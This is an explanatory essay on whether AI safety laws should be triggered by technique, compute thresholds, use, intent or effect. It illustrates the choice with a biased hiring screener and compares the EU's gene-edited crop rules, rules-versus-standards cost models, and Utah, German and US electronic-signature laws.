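# Should AI safety rules target purposes and intents, or specific techniques?

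## What does it mean for a rule to target a purpose or a technique?

AI safety rules are the laws and regulations through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Each rule has a trigger, which is the fact that makes it apply to someone, and a requirement, which is what that person must then do or avoid. Drafters have tried very different triggers. A rule can apply to anyone who builds a system by a particular method, such as machine learning (fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its steps), or with more than a set amount of computation. It can instead apply to a use, such as hiring, to the intent of the person who builds or uses the system, or to the harm that results. Lawyers, legislators and computer scientists disagree about which triggers work best as the technology changes.

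This choice comes up often. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", though Colorado's AI Act deals with bias in automated decisions and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

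"Purpose" can mean the job a system does, which triggers a use-based rule, or what a person had in mind, which triggers an intent-based rule. Product law adds the term "intended purpose", which falls between the two. It means the use the maker states for a product, whatever the maker privately hoped.

### One harm, five triggers

Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers now let AI agents score and reject résumés before any person reads them. Suppose a retail chain fits a scoring program to ten years of its own hiring decisions. Its managers preferred men in those years, and the program reproduces that preference, though nobody at the chain wanted it to. As a result, 30% of male applicants get an interview, compared with 18% of female applicants. Auditors express this gap as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided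 by that of the group with the highest rate. Here the ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.30, or 0.6.

A legislator could write the rule in at least five ways:

- **Named method:** anyone who screens applicants with a machine-learning model must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year.
- **Compute threshold:** anyone who screens applicants with a model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must have it audited.
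- **Use:** anyone who screens applicants with software of any kind must have it audited.
- **Intent:** no one may screen applicants with the aim of disadvantaging a protected group.
- **Effect:** no one may screen applicants in a way that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whatever they meant.

The named-method rule covers the chain but misses a competitor whose recruiter writes a filter by hand that rejects anyone with a year's gap in employment, which may well exclude more mothers than fathers. New York City's hiring law, in force since 2023, is close to a named-method rule, though it also specifies a use. New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. According to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a technique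 counts only if it produces a prediction or classification and also identifies the inputs and their relative importance. A filter whose criteria and weights a recruiter fixed by hand would seem to fall outside the law.

The compute threshold gives the strangest results. Training a model means running examples through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens make about 6 × 10^24. The chain's program might be a simple regression with 1,000 inputs fitted to 100,000 old applications. One pass through the data takes a few hundred million operations, and a hundred passes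 take a few times 10^10, more than a hundred trillion times below the threshold. The chain therefore escapes the rule, while a firm that uses a huge general-purpose model only to check that drivers hold a licence must pay for an audit. Compute is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the risk, and it is a bad one for hiring bias. This example doesn't show how well the thresholds now in force track other dangers.

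A use trigger covers both the chain and the competitor with the hand-written filter, along with many firms whose software does no harm. But it can miss harm that happens just outside the use it defines. New York's city agency says that its law does not apply when an employer scans a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. A biased program could exclude women at that stage by never inviting them to apply.

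The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) targets intent. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact (an outcome that falls harder on one group) is not enough by itself to show that intent. A company whose system has a disparate impact therefore escapes liability unless other evidence, such as an email, shows intent. An employer who instructs a model to mark down older applicants has broken the rule even if the instruction changes no score. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem, and intent is hard to prove.

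The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since 1 January 2026, targets effects by making it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating in recruitment, hiring or promotion. An employer in the chain's position is exposed to liability whatever it intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces this approach to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision about ordinary employment practices, which Congress later wrote into statute. A rule triggered by effects misses those that have not happened yet or that nobody has measured.

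The triggers therefore differ in timing almost as much as in coverage. A regulator can know the method, the compute and the use before the first applicant applies, so those triggers can carry preventive duties such as audits. An effect shows up only in results, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the other applicants scored. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that rules that respond to harm let society learn from experience, but that victims bear the harm first and must then seek compensation through slow and expensive procedures.

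### Trigger and requirement are separate choices

A rule's trigger can be neutral about technique while its requirement is very specific. Suppose a law requires every image generator to embed one named watermark, a hidden signal that marks a picture as machine-made. If someone publishes a tool that strips that watermark, the rule fails, even though its trigger still covers every generator, whatever method it uses. California's AI Transparency Act is looser. As Curl and Rozenshtein describe it, the act requires developers to enable watermarking and provenance features, which leaves room to change the method.

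Conversely, a rule could apply only to people who fine-tune models, yet require nothing more specific than reasonable care. Colorado's AI Act avoids naming techniques in either its scope or its requirements. It applies to systems used for high-risk decisions and requires "reasonable care" against discrimination. Developers must therefore work out what care consists of, though the Act gives them some help by also requiring risk management programmes and impact assessments.

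The Illinois statute combines the two in one sentence, which contains both an effect trigger and a ban on using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The ban is a narrow, technique-based rule. An employer who uses commuting distance instead of zip codes avoids it, though the effect trigger may still cover the result.

New York's requirement has a problem that changing its trigger would not fix. For tools that give each candidate a score, the city's revised rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the twenty highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews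 only those twenty people, no woman gets an interview. The law also requires employers to publish the audit figures but not to act on any gap they show. Employers are liable for the discrimination itself only under other laws.

### Three techniques, one result

Technique-based rules have problems largely because engineers can usually get the same result in several ways. Three common ways recur throughout AI law.

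*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. The extra training shifts the model's parameters, so the change stays in the model whatever a user later types.

*Retrieval* does not change the model's parameters. When a request comes in, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model works from. Changing the documents therefore changes the answers without any training.

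*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The new model picks up much of the other's behaviour, often using a small fraction of the compute it took to train the original.

Suppose the retail chain now rebuilds its screener on a modern language model. One engineer fine-tunes the model on the ten years of past decisions. Another stores those decisions in a database, and the software retrieves the ten most similar past applicants, with their outcomes, for each new résumé. A third distils the fine-tuned model into a small one that runs on an office computer. All three screeners can carry the managers' old preference for men. A rule about fine-tuned models covers the first screener but not the second, and whether it covers the third is debatable. Under a compute threshold, the distilled model probably counts as small unless the threshold includes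 the operations used to train the model it was distilled from.

The unclear boundary between a model and a system makes this worse. Many AI laws give one set of duties to providers of the model and another to providers of products built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus everything added to it. Under these definitions, fine-tuning alters the model and retrieval alters only the system, so two engineers who produce the same biased ranking, one by each method, could have different duties. The distinction mattered in a Chinese prosecution over the chatbot app AlienChat, where the court placed the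 fault with the app's developers and not with the underlying model, because parts of the surrounding system had elicited the obscene material.

### When a rule goes stale

A rule is stale when technical change has made it under-inclusive, over-inclusive, unclear or unused, and each of these problems has a visible sign. A hypothetical rule from 2019 requires a bias audit of any hiring tool "trained by supervised learning on labelled applications".

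- **Missed cases.** An employer pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. No one trained anything on applications, so the rule does not apply.
- **Wrongly caught cases.** A tool that sorts applications by the language they are written in still needs its yearly bias audit.
- **Disputes over scope.** A supplier trains a model mostly on unlabelled text and adds a few thousand labelled applications at the end, and lawyers argue over whether that is enough.
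- **Disuse.** Fewer and fewer employers file audits, and the regulator stops asking.

New York's law already shows some of these signs. National Law Review reported that the city's final rules widened the definition of covered techniques by dropping a condition from the earlier draft, so the wording needed fixing before enforcement began. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide whether the law covers them, and that only nineteen audits appeared in its first six months. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

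This evidence is not enough to call the law stale. Six months is too short for hiring software to have outgrown the definition, and weak enforcement would leave the register empty whatever the law's trigger. Disuse is the least reliable of the four signs of staleness. It indicates staleness only when the missing cases involve techniques that the drafters did not foresee.

### Schuett's case against the word "AI"

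Most of these difficulties are worst when a law simply applies to "AI". Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, revised after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, argues that legislators should not use the term to set a law's scope. Schuett starts from six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from European and American legal principles and good drafting practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

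Existing definitions of AI do well only on flexibility. They are over-inclusive because they cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some are also under-inclusive. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians isn't AI, even though regulators should worry about it. The definitions are also vague, since many define machine intelligence by comparison with human intelligence, which has no generally accepted definition.

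Schuett instead proposes starting with the risk and defining the law's scope by what causes it. These causes are technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do, such as moving physical objects or making decisions without a human). None of these passes all six tests alone. Technical approaches are precise, but they catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and today's methods may fall out of use. Applications avoid most over-inclusion, though new ones keep appearing. Capabilities stay relevant as technology changes but cover too much, since a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move things. Schuett therefore recommends combining the three, as in a rule covering law enforcement's use of facial recognition based on supervised learning. In Schuett's view, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act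 already worked this way, because its definition of AI was an "empty shell" and the substance lay in one annex of techniques and another of high-risk applications.

Schuett does not mention a drawback of this recommendation. Each element joined with "and" removes cases, so the combined rule catches fewer harmless systems but also misses more harmful ones. It would no longer cover a police force that switched to a facial recognition system trained some other way. Schuett also seems too confident that technical approaches are easy to identify. The paper criticises the Commission for treating a recruiting system built on a simple statistical approach like one built on supervised learning. But a regression fitted to past hiring decisions, such as the retail chain's program, is a simple statistical approach that also meets the paper's recommended definition of supervised learning, a function learned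 from labelled examples.

For artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, Schuett shifts the emphasis to capabilities. A system that can do nearly anything is hard to define by its applications, and it is uncertain which method will produce one. Schuett therefore suggests naming capabilities that could lead to such a system, such as the ability to improve itself repeatedly.

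### Who favours which trigger

Supporters of technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate functions and consequences without naming or favouring a technology, tend to prefer rules that target uses and effects. Schuett quotes the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who would rather have rules against unsafe driving than rules that decide whether a car is a robot. Colorado's legislature based its AI rules on uses, and the European Commission partly did the same.

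Compute thresholds appeal mainly to legislators worried about catastrophic risk from the largest models, as in California's frontier act. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who would go further. They think regulation should prevent harm from unsafe architectures before it occurs and promote safer ones.

American discrimination law has moved towards rules based on intent. The first Texas bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* of 2024, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact". In March 2025 its sponsor replaced it with the intent-based version, a change that the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Texas Two Step*, links to federal moves against disparate-impact claims. In June 2026 the US Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission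 (EEOC) that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional, objecting that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson defend effect-based liability in a reply summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They say that the department misdescribed how the standard of proof works, and that the doctrine targets practices that exclude groups arbitrarily and without justification. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the department's opinion does not change the federal statute, and that private and state-law disparate-impact claims remain available.

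## What is technology neutrality for, and who disputes it?

Technology neutrality is the usual starting point for law on computers and communications. The European Commission's handbook on good lawmaking includes it, and EU legislators have applied it for years to telecoms, data protection and cybersecurity. The US Copyright Act likewise defines a copy as an object that holds a work "by any method now known or later developed". Ohm (2010) observed in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* that almost everyone who had considered the choice, whatever their politics, preferred neutral laws to technology-specific ones, but that few explained why in detail.

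They also meant different things by the term. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) distinguished several uses of it and asked whether neutrality is really as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie".

### Three meanings that can conflict

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) distinguish three meanings of technology neutrality in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a European think tank, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft.

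*Equal treatment* means that technologies doing the same job should face the same rules. The retail chain's trained résumé scorer and its competitor's hand-written filter would need the same audit. *Longevity* means that a rule's wording should still work after the technology changes, because a legislature cannot amend a statute every six months. *Not picking winners* means that the state should let customers decide which technology succeeds and should not block approaches nobody has tried yet.

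Meyers and colleagues think all three lead to much the same advice in practice: define things by function, specify results, prefer broad principles, and let regulators fill in the details. That is often true, but the three can also conflict. Suppose a legislature requires every hiring tool to report how much weight it gave to each fact about an applicant. A simple regression can comply easily because its weights are a short list of numbers, but a large language model has no such list. The rule therefore favors regressions, even though its wording treats all technologies alike.

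Rules that last can also hold back innovation. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) point out in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that neutral wording lets regulators extend their authority to new markets before anyone has shown a lasting problem there. Companies that can't tell whether a rule covers a new technology may put off investing in it. A law can also last for years while treating similar services unequally, as when the EU's functional definition of a communications service turned out to exclude calls made through Skype.

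Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, tested technology neutrality on electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications and cybercrime tools, and reached a more limited conclusion, that legislators should write laws abstract enough to last but concrete enough that people know how they apply. The right balance depends on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty, among other things. Koops suggests legislating at several levels, mixing abstract and concrete rules, and reviewing them periodically.

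### The case for neutral laws

A legislature may need years to amend a law, while engineers can replace a technique in months. For instance, when telephone companies moved overseas calls from satellites to fibre-optic cable, a 1978 US surveillance statute, with its wording unchanged, began to cover calls that, according to intelligence officials, Congress had meant to leave out.

Neutral laws also leave firms room to find better methods. Maxwell and Bourreau compare performance standards, which set a result, with design standards, which prescribe a particular technology. A design standard can keep a technology in use after better ones appear, and large companies have the motive and the money to lobby for the technology they already sell. They accept that a mandate can be useful, as when European governments imposed the GSM standard for mobile phones in the 1990s to create a single market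 for handsets. But the faster a technology changes, the more likely officials are to choose badly.

Evasion is probably the most serious problem for safety rules. If a firm can escape a duty by changing its method, it has a reason to change even when the new method is no safer. EU law on genetically modified crops shows how such a loophole opens and how long it can take to close.

### Crops regulated by how breeders made them

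A 2001 EU directive defines a genetically modified organism by how its genes changed. If the change could not have happened through mating or natural recombination, the developer needs a risk assessment and an authorisation before selling the plant. But the directive exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders typically expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the plants with useful random mutations. A developer who makes rapeseed tolerate a weedkiller by inserting a gene from another species therefore needs authorisation, while a breeder who gets the same tolerance by irradiating seeds does not.

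Breeders had used mutagenesis for decades before the directive, so few can have adopted it to avoid the law. Newer techniques made the gap more important. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can make a chosen mutation at a chosen place. Developers could argue that this was mutagenesis and therefore exempt. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups challenged the exemption in court. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that plants produced by mutagenesis are genetically modified organisms, and that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record.

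The ruling closed one loophole but made the law over-inclusive. A plant with a small CRISPR edit now needed full authorisation, even if irradiation, which needed no authorisation, could have produced the identical mutation. Inspectors often had no laboratory test that could tell the two plants apart.

The EU's reform of its rules on gene-edited plants took nearly eight years. The European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Parliament's announcement, which Europe Sun reprinted as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic makeup instead of by how breeders made them. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced go into category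 1 and count as conventional once officials have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes go into category 2 and still need risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1. The regulation applies from 2028.

The reform still regulates plants by technique, because it covers only those made with new genomic techniques. A herbicide-tolerant rapeseed from irradiated seeds stays exempt, while its gene-edited equivalent needs authorisation. Regnault-Roger and colleagues add that the EU still has no comparable pathway for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European food and farming organisations support the reform. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents complained that Parliament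 had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

### What neutral laws give up

A neutral law is often harder to follow. A small company can buy and install a component that a standard requires. If a performance standard sets only a result, the company has to work out which technology will achieve it, and the regulator has to check whether the company met the standard. Maxwell and Bourreau therefore doubt that performance standards suit cases where compliance is hard to verify and failure would be very dangerous, such as the safety of nuclear power plants. This exception matters for AI safety because the most serious harms legislators fear from AI are also hard to test for in advance.

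Almada argues in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* that every version of the principle also involves delegation, because lawmakers leave others, such as an agency, a standards body, a court or the regulated firm itself, to decide whether and how technical details matter. Meyers and colleagues mostly welcome this because regulators have more expertise than legislators and can update their guidance faster. But the guidance can bring back the specificity that the legislature avoided, as the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system did. Industry standards raise a further problem because companies can pay engineers to sit on technical committees, while people affected by AI systems, such as rejected job applicants, cannot.

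Technology-neutral laws can also become outdated. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that this happened to the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose neutral defaults fitted badly with later communications technologies.

Ohm objects more fundamentally that neutrality shouldn't count as a principle at all. The only defensible principle, for Ohm, is to treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently. Border officers in the United States can search a traveller's papers without suspicion, and some lawyers invoke neutrality to argue that the same rule must apply to laptops. Ohm replies that the question is how much private information each search exposes. Once a lawyer has compared papers and laptops on that basis, also invoking neutrality counts the same consideration twice.

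Ohm also thinks it is useful for laws to go out of date. A technology-specific law works as a "technology sunset", expiring when circumstances change instead of on a fixed date. If Congress authorises one kind of surveillance and the technology changes, the government has to go back to Congress, explain what it now wants to do, and win a public vote. Under a neutral law, officials could adopt far more intrusive tools without going back to Congress.

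Whether this works depends on who loses when the law stops fitting. Ohm writes about surveillance, where a government that loses access to calls has both the motive and the influence to get a new law. The plant breeders and food industry burdened by the crop ruling had both too, and even they needed nearly eight years. With AI safety rules, the people who lose would often lack that motive or influence. When an employer replaces an audited hiring tool with one that the law does not cover, the employer saves money and the applicants probably never find out, so nobody with much influence has a reason to ask the legislature to look again. Ohm's argument is therefore much stronger for laws that limit governments than for laws that restrain companies.

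Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, share the usual aims of technology neutrality but argue that legislators sometimes need technology-specific laws to achieve them. Besides innovation and longevity, they identify a compensation objective, under which the law should specifically address a design that threatens the substance of a human right. They reason that technology is neither good nor bad but never neutral, because it makes some things easy and others hard. A right that worked well in one technical setting can therefore become ineffective in another.

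They test this on the EU's 2009 cookie law, but the hiring example shows the logic too. Suppose the law gives every rejected applicant the right to ask why. This works when a recruiter reads 50 résumés and remembers the reasons. If a language model ranks 10,000 résumés overnight and the employer keeps only the final order, the applicant can still ask, but nobody can answer. A specific duty to record what the model relied on would give this applicant roughly the same protection as one rejected by the recruiter. The same wording protected the two applicants unequally, and only a technology-specific addition made the outcome neutral again.

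The drawback is that the specific addition will become outdated. Hildebrandt and Tielemans's argument supports naming techniques in a law's requirements, where legislators can add and remove them, more than it supports using them to determine whether the law applies at all.

### What it costs to be precise

Much of the complaint about vagueness is about a different choice, between rules and standards. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know how fast they may go before they set off. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Montana used such a standard for daytime driving from 1995 until its supreme court struck it down in 1998 as too vague.

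A rule costs more to write than a standard because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. But a standard costs more each time anyone uses it, because lawyers have to predict what a court would decide and courts have to decide it. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will need to apply the law.

Suppose a rule on hiring tools costs 100 units to write and 1 unit per case, while a standard of reasonable care costs 10 units to write and 4 per case. The rule costs 90 units more to write but saves 3 units per case, so the two cost the same at 30 cases, and after that the rule is cheaper.

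If technical change forces the legislature to write the rule three times, its cost becomes 300 + *n*, and the extra drafting cost rises from 90 to 290. Dividing 290 by the saving of 3 per case gives 96.7, so the rule costs less overall only from about the 97th case. This is the economic argument against naming techniques in a fast-moving field.

This argument is weaker than it looks when a law applies to many people. In this model, an employer who pays a lawyer to read the law counts as a "case" even if nothing reaches a court. With 3,000 such cases the standard would cost 12,010 units, and the legislature could write the rule 90 times at a slightly lower total cost. The comparison depends on how many cases each version of the rule covers before it becomes outdated. In this example, a rule needs about 33 cases per version to be cheaper in the long run, since each new version costs 100 and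 saves 3 per case.

Precedent and the harm done by outdated rules, both left out so far, favour the standard. Once a court has decided a few cases about résumé scorers, later employers can rely on its decisions, and the standard starts to work like a rule. If the standard's cost per case falls from 4 units to 2 after the tenth case, the break-even point moves from 30 cases to 70 for a rule written once, and from 97 to 270 for a rule written three times. An outdated rule also lets harmful cases through until it is rewritten. If ten escape before each of the two rewrites, and each does 5 units of damage, the break-even point for the rule written three times moves from 97 cases to 130, even without the effect of precedent.

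None of these numbers measures a real law, and the model works only if the legislature does the rewriting, which the crop rules suggest it may not. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) reports a similar problem in American agencies. A new rule there involves so much analysis, review and expected litigation that officials often avoid making one, so a rule that ought to have three versions may get only one.

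Kaplow's distinction also shows that a neutral law can be precise. A ban on hiring tools with an impact ratio below 0.8 names no technique, yet it is a rule that an employer can check with simple arithmetic. A duty to "fine-tune with reasonable care" is a standard, even though it names a technique. Legislators can therefore write laws that are both neutral and precise when they can measure the outcome they care about. Measuring it well is hard, as New York's flawed median test for hiring tools showed.

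### Leaving new technology to old law

Dickinson takes the preference for general law further than most supporters of neutrality and doubts that legislators usually need new statutes for AI. Negligence, product liability, fraud, defamation and contract deal with relationships between people, whatever tools they use. Dickinson wants courts to adapt this common law, which judges build case by case, and wants innovation to go ahead until it causes demonstrable harm.

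Defamation is one of Dickinson's best examples. The law requires someone to publish a false and damaging statement, usually with at least some carelessness, but it has never required a human to have written the statement. In 1983 a Georgia court upheld a libel claim against a telephone company whose directory had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, a developer who learns that its chatbot keeps falsely accusing a real person of a crime, and doesn't correct it, could be liable under existing law.

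Courts outside the common law have stretched old words in a similar way. Leenes, a Dutch professor of technology regulation, describes a case in which the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a person could steal electricity under a law about taking goods. The court reasoned that the law was meant to protect an owner's assets, and held that electricity qualified because people can control it, transfer it and put a value on it.

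Dickinson's main historical warning comes from elevator regulation. Courts at first applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care, and then legislatures added detailed statutes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These laws aged badly, but the 1905 treatise that Dickinson relies on also records statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors. Modern elevators still have both, which suggests that a rule naming a specific technique can last a long time if the technique solves the problem well.

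Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study of a technology law gone wrong, but the act also supports a different lesson from Dickinson's. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hackers and made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to certain government computers. In 1996 Congress extended the act to nearly any computer connected to the internet. Employers and prosecutors could then argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had violated the act. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The majority held that the act covers people who obtain information they have no right to obtain, but not people who use permitted access for an improper purpose.

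Much of the trouble came from broad, neutral words that covered more and more conduct as computers spread, though Dickinson blames a hasty response to a new technology. The courts, which Dickinson prefers, also adapted slowly, taking 35 years to settle what the central phrase meant.

Proving fault is another difficulty, as Dickinson partly concedes. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems was responsible. Negligence law compensates victims when somebody was careless, which may be impossible to show in such a case. One option Dickinson lists is to leave the law unchanged and let the victim bear the loss, since the law does not compensate every accident. Many legislators would consider that outcome a reason to pass a statute.

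Others who dislike technical triggers still want new legislation. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators target uses and impacts and use technical proxies sparingly, which is close to Dickinson's preference for general rules. But they think regulators also need new tools for general-purpose models, partly because many companies may share responsibility for a harm.

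Common law also acts mostly after the event. Damages may be an adequate remedy for a false accusation or a minor collision, but they are a poor one for a disaster so large that the company responsible could never pay for it. Damages beyond what a company can pay give it little additional financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

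## What happened to e-signature and telecom laws that named a technology?

Electronic signature laws come close to a controlled comparison between rules that name a method and rules that describe a function. Within about five years, several governments tried to make contracts signed on a computer as binding as those signed in ink, but they wrote very different laws. Utah (1995) and Germany (1997) built their statutes around one cryptographic method. The US Congress and UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, described what a signature has to do. The EU accepted every kind of signature but gave one kind a stronger legal effect.

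### How a digital signature works

Lawyers use "electronic signature" for any electronic way of signing, including a typed name or a click on "I agree". A *digital signature* is one kind, made with two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can look up. Software first reduces the document to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even a comma, and then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. In a small example of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash is 2. The signer raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. The recipient raises 29 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the document so that its hash was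 5, the two numbers wouldn't match. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, so in practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The arithmetic can't show whose key it is, so a *certification authority* checks a person's identity and issues a certificate linking the person to a public key.

### Utah and Germany write the method into law

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. According to Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities*, the act set up a system of certification authorities, online databases called repositories and public-key encryption, and gave certain digital signatures legal status. The state licensed the authorities, and courts had to presume that a signature backed by a licensed authority's certificate belonged to the person named in it. Other states borrowed the design. A 1997 Minnesota bill named the method explicitly, defining a "key pair"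 as a private key and its matching public key "in an asymmetric cryptosystem".

Utah revised the act repeatedly and was slow to put it into use. In 1996 legislators repealed and re-enacted at least 18 of the 29 sections listed in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, the bill that eventually repealed the act. Utah activated its first licensed certification authority on 19 November 1997, more than two and a half years after the act became law, according to a mailing-list post by Jueneman (1997), who worked at the software company Novell. In 2000 the legislature allowed a state agency to act as a certification authority instead of requiring it to. The same year it adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a technology-neutral model statute for the states, which left Utah with two signature laws.

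By December 2005 the older law was "not being used", according to *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (Windley, 2005), written by the state's former chief information officer. The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, eleven years after the original. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons for the repeal: the newer state and federal laws were technology-neutral, and public-key systems had not been widely adopted. The repeal also had to amend twelve sections of other laws, on subjects from notaries to controlled drugs, because several of them referred to the act's digital signatures.

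Utah's act named public-key signatures, which are now widely used. Browsers use them to check websites, and phones use them to check software updates. The new signature methods meant to resist quantum computers also have a private and a public key, so they would probably fit Utah's definition. But the arrangement the act built around the method failed. A customer had to obtain a certificate before signing anything, and few shops would demand that when they could take a card number over an encrypted connection. The customer also took on a new risk. If someone forges an ink signature, the loss usually falls on whoever relied on it, but if someone stole a private key, Utah's presumption left the owner to prove that the signature was false.

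Windley thought Utah could still have made digital signatures work by issuing one with every driving licence. Estonia, whose 2000 law also described signatures in terms of private and public keys, did something very similar from 2002 by putting the keys on state identity cards. Its roughly 1.3 million people have since made hundreds of millions of digital signatures. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the way the cards' chips generated RSA keys, and the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards. It moved them to elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method, without having to amend the legal definition of a signature, which had never mentioned RSA. A law that names a broad family of techniques can therefore last if somebody supplies the infrastructure.

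Germany's 1997 act defined a digital signature as a seal made with a private key and checked with a certified public key. It set security conditions for the system but did not make such signatures equal to handwritten ones. In 2001 the German parliament replaced it with a law on "electronic signatures" to implement an EU directive, and changed the civil code so that the most secure kind could satisfy most legal requirements for written form. Take-up stayed low, and in 2011 the government abandoned ELENA, a scheme to let people claim benefits with electronic proof of earnings, because too few people had the signatures it required. The 1997 act lasted only four years, but EU harmonisation ended it, and its more neutral successor did not solve the shortage of users.

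### Laws that describe what a signature does

Under UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, an electronic signature must use a method that identifies the signer and shows that the signer approves of the contents, and the method must be as reliable as is appropriate for the purpose. A typed name might do for an order of office paper but not for the sale of a house. More than 80 countries have passed laws based on the model or influenced by it. But the reliability condition meant that a person who had undoubtedly signed could try to escape the contract by arguing that the method was unreliable. A 2005 UN convention fixed this by also accepting any method that had in fact identified the signer and shown approval.

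The E-SIGN Act, which Congress passed in 2000, bars denying a signature legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form". It defines an electronic signature as an electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The definition depends partly on intent, so if two people click the same button and only one means to sign, only that person has signed.

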